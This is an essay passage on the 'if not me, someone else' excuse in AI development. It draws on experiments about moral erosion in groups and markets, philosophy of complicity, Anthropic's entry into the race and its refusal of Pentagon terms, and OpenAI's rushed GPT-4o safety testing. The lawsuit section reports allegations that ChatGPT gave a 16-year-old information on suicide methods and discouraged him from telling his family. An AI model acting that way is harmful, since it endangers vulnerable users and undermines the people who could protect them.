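Falk and Szech explain the increase with a simple formula. A person takes the money if

u − p × c > 0

where u is what the money is worth to her, c is the moral cost of causing the deaths, and p is the probability that her choice decides the outcome. Suppose a mouse's death would weigh on her as much as losing €15. When she decides alone, p is 1, and 10 − 15 is negative, so she refuses. In a group, eight deaths might weigh on her as much as losing €80. But if she thinks there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the other seven will all refuse, the sum is 10 − 8, and she takes the money.

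Participants' beliefs fitted this account. The more likely people thought they were to be pivotal, the less likely they were to take the money, by about eight percentage points for every ten-point increase in their estimate. Of the seventeen people who thought that nobody else in their group would take it, only one did. Yet about 18 per cent of those who saw no chance of being pivotal still refused. They gave up €10 even though they believed that refusing would not change the outcome, so some people evidently follow a rule against killing whatever others do.

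Many participants also overestimated their influence. A quarter put their chance of being pivotal at 35 per cent or more. If the other seven had refused as often as people who decided alone, the true chance would have been just over 1 per cent. Some may therefore have behaved well partly because they overestimated that chance.

A second experiment, with 481 people, supports this. Participants could keep €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, a single selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation of €120. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money, compared with 58.3 per cent in groups that chose simultaneously and 72.1 per cent in groups that chose in turn. Everyone then unexpectedly had to decide again. The share of selfish choices rose by 12.5 and 14.2 percentage points in the two kinds of group, whose members now knew whether someone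 had destroyed the donation, but by less than one point among people deciding alone.

The groups whose members chose in turn most resemble AI companies, which can see what their rivals have released. People who went first donated about as often as people deciding alone. Once one member had kept the money, hardly anyone after them refused it, and by then refusing would not have saved the donation. The excuse that refusing makes no difference was accurate for these later members. It is much weaker for the person who goes first, when the donation can still be saved, though only 2 of the 30 groups saved it.

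### Acts that a norm condemns

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" directly in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017). In a competitive market, unlike in the two-person bargains, a competitor can take a profitable deal that one trader turns down on ethical grounds. Bartling and Özdemir studied selfish acts that a social norm classes as immoral and selfish acts that no norm covers. Where no norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly when another participant could do so in their place, but they did not use the excuse when a norm condemned the act.

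Falk and Szech's formula would not predict this difference, because if somebody else will do the harm anyway, refusing is equally pointless with or without a norm. One explanation is that a norm such as "don't take bribes" applies to a person whatever others do, so expecting others to take the bribe is no excuse for taking it. Without a norm, people have to judge an act by its effects, and an act seems to have none if someone else would have done it anyway.

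A later experiment casts doubt on how much protection a norm gives. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman recruited 1,022 people in the Netherlands. In each market, five buyers and five sellers traded imaginary goods for real money, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. In some markets each person could trade only one or three units, so if she held back, some units would stay untraded. In other markets anyone could trade all fifteen units, so other people could make the trades she declined. Early trades were lucrative, but the last ones left only €0.20 for the buyer and seller to share.

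| Limit for each trader | Possible trades completed | Traders who attempted the €0.20 trades |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three units | 78.3% | 32% |
| All fifteen units | 99% | 83% |

Only 9 per cent of the people in the unlimited market were willing to cancel a donation for €0.20 when they decided alone. They still cared about vaccines, since they gave up substantial sums to protect donations both before and after trading. Ziegler and colleagues also found evidence against Bartling's view that repetition explains the whole effect. Over four rounds, 89 per cent of traders in the one-unit market cancelled a donation at least once for €1.50 or less, compared with 59 per cent of people who made the decision alone four times.

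Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a few ruthless traders had done most of the damage in the unlimited market by forming groups entirely of people whose concern for the donations was close to average, and telling them so. These groups still completed 99.8 per cent of the possible trades. In another test, some traders learned that many people in an earlier session had been willing to trade at a certain point, and others learned that nobody had. Those told that nobody had been willing expected fewer of the others to trade, and the first movers among them were 26 percentage points less likely to trade themselves. Traders' expectations of others therefore influenced their decisions, and were not just justifications they gave afterwards.

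When Ziegler and colleagues asked participants about taking €1 instead of making a €1.50 donation, 841 of the 1,022 rated it socially inappropriate. Traders in the unlimited market condemned such trades about as much as traders in the other markets did, but still made them. One wrote afterwards that "my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow".

This is hard to reconcile with Bartling and Özdemir's result. The strength of the norm may partly explain the difference. On average, people rated the trades only "somewhat" inappropriate, and less inappropriate than the same act outside a market. Traders also repeatedly saw others break the norm, and people may stop following a norm when they no longer expect anyone else to follow it.

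The excuse may also weaken the norm itself. Danzer and Holzmann, who study consumers, found that replacement excuses affect how common people think selfish behaviour is and how acceptable they think others find it. Similarly, Ziegler and colleagues found that people who had traded in the multi-unit markets afterwards overestimated how selfish their fellow participants were. They had seen people trade who would have behaved better on their own, and took the trading as evidence of character. An AI executive who concludes from her rivals' hurried releases that they don't care about safety could be making the same mistake, as could rivals who conclude the same about her.

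### An industry whose norms are still forming

The difference between acts with and without a norm matters for AI because the industry has clear norms about some things and none about others. Almost everyone would condemn a company that knowingly sold a model to people planning to release a plague, and few would accept the excuse that the buyers would have bought it elsewhere. There is no equally clear norm about how many weeks of testing a new model needs, or how many test results a safety team may leave unexplained. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the replacement excuse will tempt executives most in decisions of this second kind, which they also make most often.

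The companies' own conduct helps set those norms. Suppose most developers test a new model for eight weeks, and one cuts this to two because it expects a rival to do the same. That developer is taking advantage of the lack of a norm and making it harder for eight weeks to become one. A company that publicly keeps to eight weeks and explains why gives employees and journalists a standard by which to judge the others. The Dutch markets suggest that agreeing with a standard may not be enough for people to follow it, and that they also need some reason to expect others to follow it.

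Ziegler and colleagues recommend limiting what each trader may do, because each person's restraint then affects the outcome. They base this on the three-unit market, where the same total volume was available but the excuse was much weaker. A quota for the whole market can have the opposite effect, since anyone who holds back frees a permit for someone else. The researchers expected that traders might support individual limits, because the traders themselves had disapproved of the outcome.

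One experiment gives some reason to doubt that replaceable people will vote for rules that bind everyone. Holzmann (2026) made participants more replaceable as consumers and then let them vote on a carbon price. Support fell by five percentage points when the revenue would go to the general state budget, and did not fall under the other two uses. A carbon price differs from a limit on each person, but the result is still discouraging. By Friedenberg and Halpern's reasoning, people who expect others to behave badly have more reason to seek a common rule, but these participants were, if anything, slightly less keen on one.

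The participants in these experiments were mostly students making anonymous decisions about small sums. An AI executive may have billions at stake, which should make the excuse more tempting. But she also acts under her own name, has months to think, and can call her rivals or lobby for a law. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, so the percentages are not reliable estimates of how executives behave.

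### How observers assign blame

Psychologists have also studied the excuse "it would have made no difference" by asking observers how responsible they think a person is. *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) describes a small experiment about a goalkeeper who dives the wrong way. In one picture he could have saved the penalty by diving the right way, and in the other the ball was out of his reach in any case. Of 21 people, 14 blamed him more for the first goal, 7 blamed him equally for both, and nobody blamed him more for the second. Many observers therefore blamed him less for the same mistake when avoiding it would not have prevented the goal.

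Observers do not always excuse a person because the harm would have happened anyway. Gerstenberg and Lagnado also discuss a case modelled on an experiment by David Mandel. A woman puts a lethal dose of poison in a man's beer, but before it can work, a second attacker shoots him dead. The victim was going to die anyway, so the gunman hardly changed the odds of his death. Participants in Mandel's similar case still rated the final act, which killed the victim, as the more important cause. People seem readier to excuse someone who failed to prevent a harm that nobody could have prevented than someone who directly caused the harm.

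Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan found in 2013 that people hold a group member more responsible the closer she came to being pivotal, which Chockler and Halpern's formula measures, and the more critical her contribution seemed beforehand. A person whose part looked essential when the work began may therefore get more of the blame for a mistake, even if the group would have failed anyway.

The most direct test of replaceability is by Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*. Participants read about villages that build ships, each of which needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. In every story one of each helped and the ship was a success, but the number of other people who could have filled each role ranged from none to three. Fifty participants rated how responsible each helper was, from 0 to 100. Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that the ratings would fall as it became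 easier to replace the helper, which they measured as

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of possible replacements and p is the chance that any one of them would have been free to help. The ratings fitted best when p was 0.4. On that estimate, a carpenter whom nobody could replace scores about 88. With one possible replacement he scores about 77, with two about 70, and with three about 66. Even if a replacement were certain, the same calculation would leave him with about 60.

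Observers therefore judged replaceable people less responsible, but far from free of responsibility. The formula better described the judgments of 32 of the 50 participants, while the other 18 came closer to holding all the helpers equally responsible because all had contributed equally.

These figures measure credit for building a ship, so they may not apply to blame for a harmful AI model. Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to follow the same pattern but tested only good outcomes. Another fifty participants rated gears in a machine instead of craftspeople and gave similar answers, which suggests that people were judging causal importance more than moral fault. If the pattern does hold for both blame and credit, a developer who says that a rival would have built the same dangerous model should also expect less credit for any cures its models find that a rival's model would have found too.

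Executives can also try to shift blame to someone else inside the company. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied blame-shifting in 2012 with a game in which one player could choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or leave the choice to a second player. Those who lost out could then pay to punish the others. When the second player chose the unfair division, they mostly punished him rather than the first player. The chance to avoid punishment was a strong motive for handing over the choice.

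Wu and Gerstenberg cite a 2020 study by Ana Gantman and colleagues, in which people held the person who made a decision more responsible than the person who carried it out. This result is compatible with Bartling and Fischbacher's, although the two seem to point in opposite directions. Bartling and Fischbacher's second player made a real choice, while someone who merely carries out a decision does not. Observers would probably still put most of the blame on a chief executive who orders a release. They might blame her much less if she asked the safety team to decide, after giving it a week for a month's work, though on Thompson's account she should have known that a rushed team would probably make mistakes.

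## Anthropic's choice to compete and its refusal of Pentagon terms

The people in those experiments expected that if they refused, somebody else would do much the same harm. The choice is harder for someone who expects to do less damage than her replacement would. The English philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart.

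George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job, which supports the family, strains them all. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to someone without his scruples, who is likely to pursue the research with more zeal.

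A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, seems bound to tell George to take the job, because his family gains and the weapons research slows down. Williams thought this answer was wrong, but he objected more to how easily utilitarians reach it. They hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George's convictions therefore count only as one set of preferences among many, and what he must do with his life depends on how zealous the other chemist is. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and the commitments he lives by.

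Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have several replies. The blunt one is that George would be putting his own conscience ahead of the lives of anyone the faster research kills. Peter Railton argued more subtly in 1984 that a person may do more good over a lifetime if his commitments are too firm to break, even when breaking one would help. A consequentialist can therefore want George to be the kind of man who refuses. A consequentialist can also doubt the older chemist's forecast, because George would be the least willing worker in a laboratory that rewards results, and within ten years he might lose his job or his scruples.

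Anthropic has twice faced a version of George's choice. Its founders in effect accepted the job when they decided to build frontier models. In February 2026, the company in effect turned down a job when it refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models.

### The case for a careful builder

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded the company in 2021. He explained why in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run. He thinks the risk of an AI disaster depends on how developers train and test their models, rather than being fixed, and that a careful developer can lower it for the whole industry. In his view, other companies can adopt the safety techniques such a developer publishes. Its good practices also attract talented people, which pushes rivals to match them, and its published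 risk analyses help outsiders oversee all developers.

Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and denies that it means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

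Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic has handled this imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy.

He claims that Anthropic makes the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This is a justification, so it depends on what Anthropic has changed. If Anthropic has not lowered the risk, the justification fails, regardless of the competitive pressure on the company.

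George's case is misleading here in one respect. He keeps the zealous chemist out by taking the laboratory's only post, whereas Anthropic's founders added a developer to those already at work without keeping anyone out. To see why this matters, suppose that four developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that a careful newcomer has a 2 per cent chance. These figures are invented for illustration.

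| Situation | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Four developers at 5% each | 18.5% |
| The newcomer joins and nobody else changes | 20.2% |
| The newcomer drives one of the four out of business | 16.0% |
| The newcomer joins and its example lowers the others to 4% | 16.8% |
| The newcomer joins and the others hurry, which raises them to 6% | 23.5% |

An extra developer adds risk, however careful it is, unless it displaces a worse one or makes the others safer. In this example, the newcomer has to reduce each rival's risk from 5 per cent to about 4.5 per cent to keep the total risk from rising. If its arrival also makes them hurry, it has to offset that added risk as well.

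Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's participation spreads good practice or how much it speeds up AI development. Amodei's evidence that good practice spreads comes from his own experience of hiring, and he does not say which practices his rivals took up or whether they would have done so anyway. The evidence on acceleration is mixed. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, assessed some of it in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He credits the company with costly steps in its early years to avoid pushing the frontier. But he also reports some evidence that early investors thought it had promised never to push the frontier, and it now does so. He thinks its researchers have played a meaningful role in speeding up the field, including through Amodei's work on the early GPT models at OpenAI.

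Carlsmith likes today's industry less when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he adds a caution that applies to Amodei's claim: one has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some would presumably be at OpenAI or Google, arguing for longer tests there.

### A rule with no exception for the careful

Amodei's critics can grant that Anthropic is the most careful developer and still object to it, because they think nobody should build such systems yet. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers with bridge engineers, who generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. An engineer who thought a bridge that likely to collapse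 could not justify opening it by showing that a rival firm builds worse ones.

The critics have a good reason for refusing to make exceptions. The founders of OpenAI worried in 2015 about what Google would do with advanced AI, and the founders of Anthropic later worried about OpenAI. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, later started xAI. A rule that exempts anyone who thinks they are more careful than the existing developers would have exempted all of them.

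Each new company also makes the replacement claim more accurate for the next. Musk said in 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. By joining, he gave other companies one more rival to cite when making the same argument. In the earlier example of five companies, each with an even chance of holding back, one company's restraint had a 1 in 16 chance of preventing a release. Adding a sixth company lowers that chance to 1 in 32.

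The best reply is that no such rule is in force. Carlsmith accepts much of what the critics say. He does not think the benefits of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, justify the risk of building it with present knowledge. In his view "the only viable justifications" appeal to the possibility that somebody else will build it anyway, and in a wiser and better coordinated world no company would be allowed to try. But he denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down alone. Some developers have said things that suggest they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic would not be deciding for them by stopping. This weakens the argument that, if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each company should follow the policy it would want all of them to follow.

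This reply is a persuasive argument against stopping alone, but it commits Anthropic to supporting the rule, since a developer that competes only because the rule is not in force should want it in force. Amodei partly meets this commitment. He proposes laws to slow AI development, and cooperation with China on safety alongside limits on chip exports, but he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes that safe development is possible, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

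Amodei does not say in the essay what evidence would convince the company to stop. Carlsmith wrote that a time may come when it would be a good idea for Anthropic to drop out, and that he wished he were more confident that the company would recognise it and act, given the commercial momentum. A reader asked him what conditions would justify dropping out. The promise to stop is the least specific part of Amodei's case, and it is the most important part if the critics are right that no developer can yet build superintelligence safely.

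### The people who join

William Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, which tried to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he imagines being a physicist on the Manhattan Project, hearing about Hiroshima and knowing that he had "some small share of the responsibility". By his definition, Alice is racing Bob if she does something that would otherwise be bad for other people because it improves her chance of beating him and she thinks the world would be better off if she won. She can be racing even if nothing she does makes Bob go faster.

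Saunders thinks that anyone who races should write down beforehand the conditions for stopping, keep checking how close the rivals are so as not to "race your own shadow", and seriously attempt alternatives such as negotiation. A company that follows these principles has to keep checking the claim that "somebody else would win" instead of assuming it. Joseph Rotblat in effect did this when he left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb.

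Saunders and some colleagues at OpenAI persuaded the company to promise not to release models it rated as High or Critical risk unless it could first reduce the risk. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, Saunders saw little serious effort to find an alternative to racing, and he resigned. When he left, he received an agreement under which departing staff could lose their shares, potentially worth millions, if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped this practice after it became public. His default advice to employees who see bad decisions go uncorrected is to leave, though such agreements make leaving less useful as a warning to others.

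Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. At the time, he wrote that AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. He thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks he could be right to work there even if it did more harm than good. He reasons that a new employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever her employer is already doing, but that her own work may do enough good to outweigh the harm.

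One commenter replied that the essay reads as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Another, on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares in the company, since he might one day have to judge that training a model further was unsafe. Carlsmith had said that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford a fall in the shares' value, and admitted that they might still distort his judgment. The commenter has the stronger argument, because the shares give Carlsmith a financial stake in the company's success that George did not have in the weapons research.

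Philosophers who write about complicity hold that an employee answers for more than the difference she makes. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that a person is accountable for what a group does if she intentionally does her part in it. He applies this to the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, holding the thousands of airmen who took part accountable even though no single crew made much difference to the firestorm. An engineer who makes Anthropic's training runs faster is doing her part in building its models. On this view, she is accountable even if her contribution was tiny or the company would have hired someone else.

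Kutz's principle explains why she has something to answer for, but is much less help in judging how much. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), distinguish people who carry out a wrong together from people who contribute to a wrong that others carry out. A contributor's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly she acted, how much she contributed, and how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. They also think complicity can be right, all things considered. Aid workers who feed refugees in a camp controlled by killers may strengthen the killers and still be right to stay.

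If the critics are right that founding Anthropic was wrong, Amodei would be one of the people who committed that wrong, since he helped decide that the company should exist and how fast it should build. A junior engineer contributes to a plan she did not make and cannot change. She is also easier to replace than he was, because many people could do her job and very few could have founded a frontier developer. Kutz would not accept being replaceable as an excuse, but on Lepora and Goodin's account she still deserves much less blame than Amodei.

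Carlsmith is a harder case, because some factors reduce his responsibility and others increase it. He has little control over the company and supports efforts to restrain the whole industry, so he hardly shares its purpose of building ever more capable models. But he knew the dangers better than almost anyone who has taken such a job, and unlike George, he was not short of work. If Anthropic causes a catastrophe, he will not have Hinton's excuse that he did not see it coming. He seems to accept this, and says he will admit it and leave if he comes to think the job was a mistake.

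### The Pentagon's demand

By early 2026 the US military and intelligence agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), wanted suppliers to permit any lawful use. Most of the dates below come from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

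| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts |
| 24 February | He meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | OpenAI reaches its own agreement |
| 2 March | OpenAI announces extra limits on surveillance |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a "significant supply chain risk" |
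| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 27 August | A judge in California rules against a parallel designation |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by 2 votes to 1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he feared that AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable, and he allowed that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. Only the first objection resembles George's,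 since the second is closer to an engineer's refusal to sell a part she expects to fail.

He also said the department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. Officials offered new wording the night before he refused, but an Anthropic spokesperson said it would have let the department disregard the safeguards "at will", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). The department said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions.

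The penalties went well beyond the loss of a contract worth about $200 million. The government told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the department could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company in this way, and she called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

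The Washington court, ruling under a different law, reached the opposite conclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

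Anthropic's refusal shows that a rich company could say no, but a smaller supplier might not have survived the same treatment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyers, in their petition for a rehearing, argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If the ruling stands, the next company that gives in to the Pentagon will have a stronger excuse of compulsion than any company that blames its competitors, because a government can punish a refusal, while a competitor can only profit from it.

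### Whether OpenAI supplied what Anthropic refused

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI defended its decision to sign rather than claiming it had no choice. It said that the armed forces need strong AI models and that it wanted to ease the dispute between the government and the AI companies. It also claimed that its agreement had better protections than Anthropic's contract, and listed the same two prohibitions plus a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. Because OpenAI is arguing that its decision was right, its claims have to be checked against the agreement's terms.

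The contract allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", nearly the wording Anthropic rejected. On surveillance, the first version ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, and tied even that limit to existing law. This did not address Amodei's complaint, because buying people's records in bulk is legal. The language OpenAI announced on 2 March addresses much of it. It prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies, and OpenAI said that agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its models. A lawyer for the department could still use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" to argue that some surveillance is allowed.

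The clause on weapons is weaker, because it bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that the contract would prevent fully autonomous weapons anyway, because it keeps the models in the cloud and such weapons would need a model on the device itself. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its connection, but less so for software in a data centre that picks targets and passes them on. OpenAI also runs its own safety software and involves staff with security clearances, so it may notice misuse that a contract alone would not prevent.

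The department found other suppliers. Emil Michael, its chief technology official, said in September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that users of Maven, a military intelligence platform, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was defending his own policy, so his praise for the replacements is weak evidence of their quality. Jeong Seung-pil (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, wrote that Claude was part of so many systems that the department finished removing it later than planned.

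Other companies replaced Anthropic as a supplier, but they did not necessarily supply what it refused. According to its published terms, OpenAI agreed to the department's general formula but kept much of what Anthropic had wanted. xAI, whose Grok model the department also uses, presumably accepted the formula too, since officials had said they would contract only with companies that did. Outsiders cannot tell whether the department is using either model for the purposes that Anthropic ruled out.

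OpenAI also differed from the zealous chemist, who was simply waiting for the post. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks OpenAI had been happy to let Anthropic bear the burden of classified work. OpenAI says it held back at first because its safeguards were not ready. Either way, an observer in January could not have been sure who would step in or on what terms, and Anthropic's refusal helped determine both.

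If another company does end up supplying the refused uses, the refusal may still have been worth making. Williams's defence of George rests on personal integrity, so it applies only loosely to a company. But a company's employees have integrity to protect, and some of Anthropic's took their jobs on the understanding that there were things they would not have to build. The refusal also had effects that do not depend on whether another company supplies those uses. OpenAI banned surveillance with purchased data four days after Amodei complained publicly that such surveillance was legal. The timing suggests that his complaint helped, though OpenAI did not credit him. By giving up a contract, Anthropic had started what looks like Amodei's race to the top, with the two companies arguing publicly for a few days about whose limits were stronger.

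However, Michael told reporters that it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute, and that the department's priority was to have several. That will make the next supplier that objects to a use easier to replace. Someone who thinks careful developers should compete might also say that Anthropic should have accepted the terms and argued for restraint from inside, since its withdrawal left more of the work to xAI. But a careful developer that agrees to everything a careless one would agree to is no longer a safer choice. The case for Amodei's decision to compete therefore depends on whether Anthropic is willing to refuse terms like the Pentagon's, and whether it chooses the right things to refuse.

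Anthropic refused the department only two uses of Claude. Amodei offered to keep serving it in every other way, and to help with a smooth transition if it chose another supplier. The equivalent for George would be to decline the post but offer to train the chemist who took it. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the armed forces had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed 156 people according to Amnesty International. He added that such a use would not have crossed the company's limits. Refusing two uses does not excuse Anthropic's part in the military uses it permits, for which it is in the same position as any other willing supplier.

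## GPT-4o's shortened safety testing and the lawsuits that name Sam Altman

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, but OpenAI faced only a rival with a product to announce in May 2024. On 13 May it released GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that handles speech and images as well as text, after safety tests that some of its staff thought were rushed. The parents of a boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their lawsuit largely concerns the decision to release GPT-4o on that date, so the excuse that OpenAI had no choice can be tested against the specific options it had.

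### Nine days in May

Most of what the public knows about the launch comes from two press investigations that relied on anonymous sources. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, reported that staff had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish them. Safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of commercial staff, but this time she said the date could not change. The sources said OpenAI chose 13 May to draw attention away from the new AI features it knew Google would present at its developer conference the next day.

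The Washington Post had published its own account in July 2024, also carried by the Sun Journal, of the tests for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI had recently adopted rules for these tests, the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply them. Testers fitted the work into one week to meet a date set by the company's "leaders", whom the article did not identify. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

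The same article also includes a good deal in OpenAI's favour. A member of the preparedness team told the reporters that the timing was "squeezed" but that a week was enough to complete the tests. In April, he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked evaluators in several cities. Even the employees who disliked the haste expected the model to pass.

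According to Kahn and colleagues, the team had preliminarily found GPT-4o safe to launch but had not entirely finished or verified its tests by launch day. A researcher later thought the model might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, its ability to change people's minds. That rating would have barred its release, because OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) repeats the company's rule that it may release only models rated "medium" or below. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flawed method and that "medium" was correct.

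OpenAI says that, in addition to the week of catastrophic-risk tests, more than 100 outside testers examined GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. The last of that work took place after the launch, while OpenAI was still holding back some of the audio and video features. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI also denied that Google influenced the launch date, and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

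### Who refused the extra time?

Adam Raine, a Californian schoolboy, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. He died on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued in San Francisco that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from letting his family find out.

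They also allege that Altman made two decisions himself. They say that in the spring of 2024 he learned the date of Google's event and moved GPT-4o's launch forward from later in the year, and that when safety staff asked for more time to look for dangerous behaviour, he "personally overruled them". The table lists these allegations beside the other accounts.

| | The Raines allege | Reporters' sources said | OpenAI said |
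|---|---|---|---|
| **Length of testing** | One week instead of months | Nine days for safety assessments; one week for catastrophic risks | One week was enough for catastrophic risks; outside testing took months |
| **Who set the date** | Altman | "Leaders" | Its safety and readiness processes |
| **Why 13 May** | To beat Google | To beat Google | Not because of any rival |
| **Who refused more time** | Altman | Murati | It disputed the reports without naming anyone |

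Nobody disputes that GPT-4o came out a day before Google's conference or that the catastrophic-risk tests took about a week, but there is a dispute about who set the release date and why. The Raines make their claims about Altman "upon information and belief", which means they have reason to think the claims are true but do not know it at first hand. They can demand documents and testimony through the court, which may prove or refute the claims.

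Neither investigation reported that Altman overruled the safety staff on GPT-4o. But Kahn and colleagues reported that he pushed for the quick release of another model, o1, in September 2024, and that somebody overruled the many teams that thought it was not ready. This makes the Raines' claim more plausible but does not prove it. Both accounts of GPT-4o could be true, since Murati may have been passing on Altman's decision. He may also have chosen the date and never heard the request to change it.

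Some of the Raines' other evidence is weaker than it looks. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch, and their lawyers expected to show that he quit over the launch, according to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a legal advocacy group. But Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and had been absent from the company since Altman's return. The Raines also quote William Saunders on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, though he had left OpenAI in February, three months before GPT-4o came out. They quote the preparedness team's admission that the testing was squeezed but omit its view that a week was enough.

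The complaint also lists as defendants ten unnamed employees who allegedly helped cut the tests short and ten unnamed investors who allegedly pressed for an early launch. The answer to Thompson's question about who shortened the test may therefore be several people, of whom the Raines have so far named only one.

### The lawsuits by late 2026

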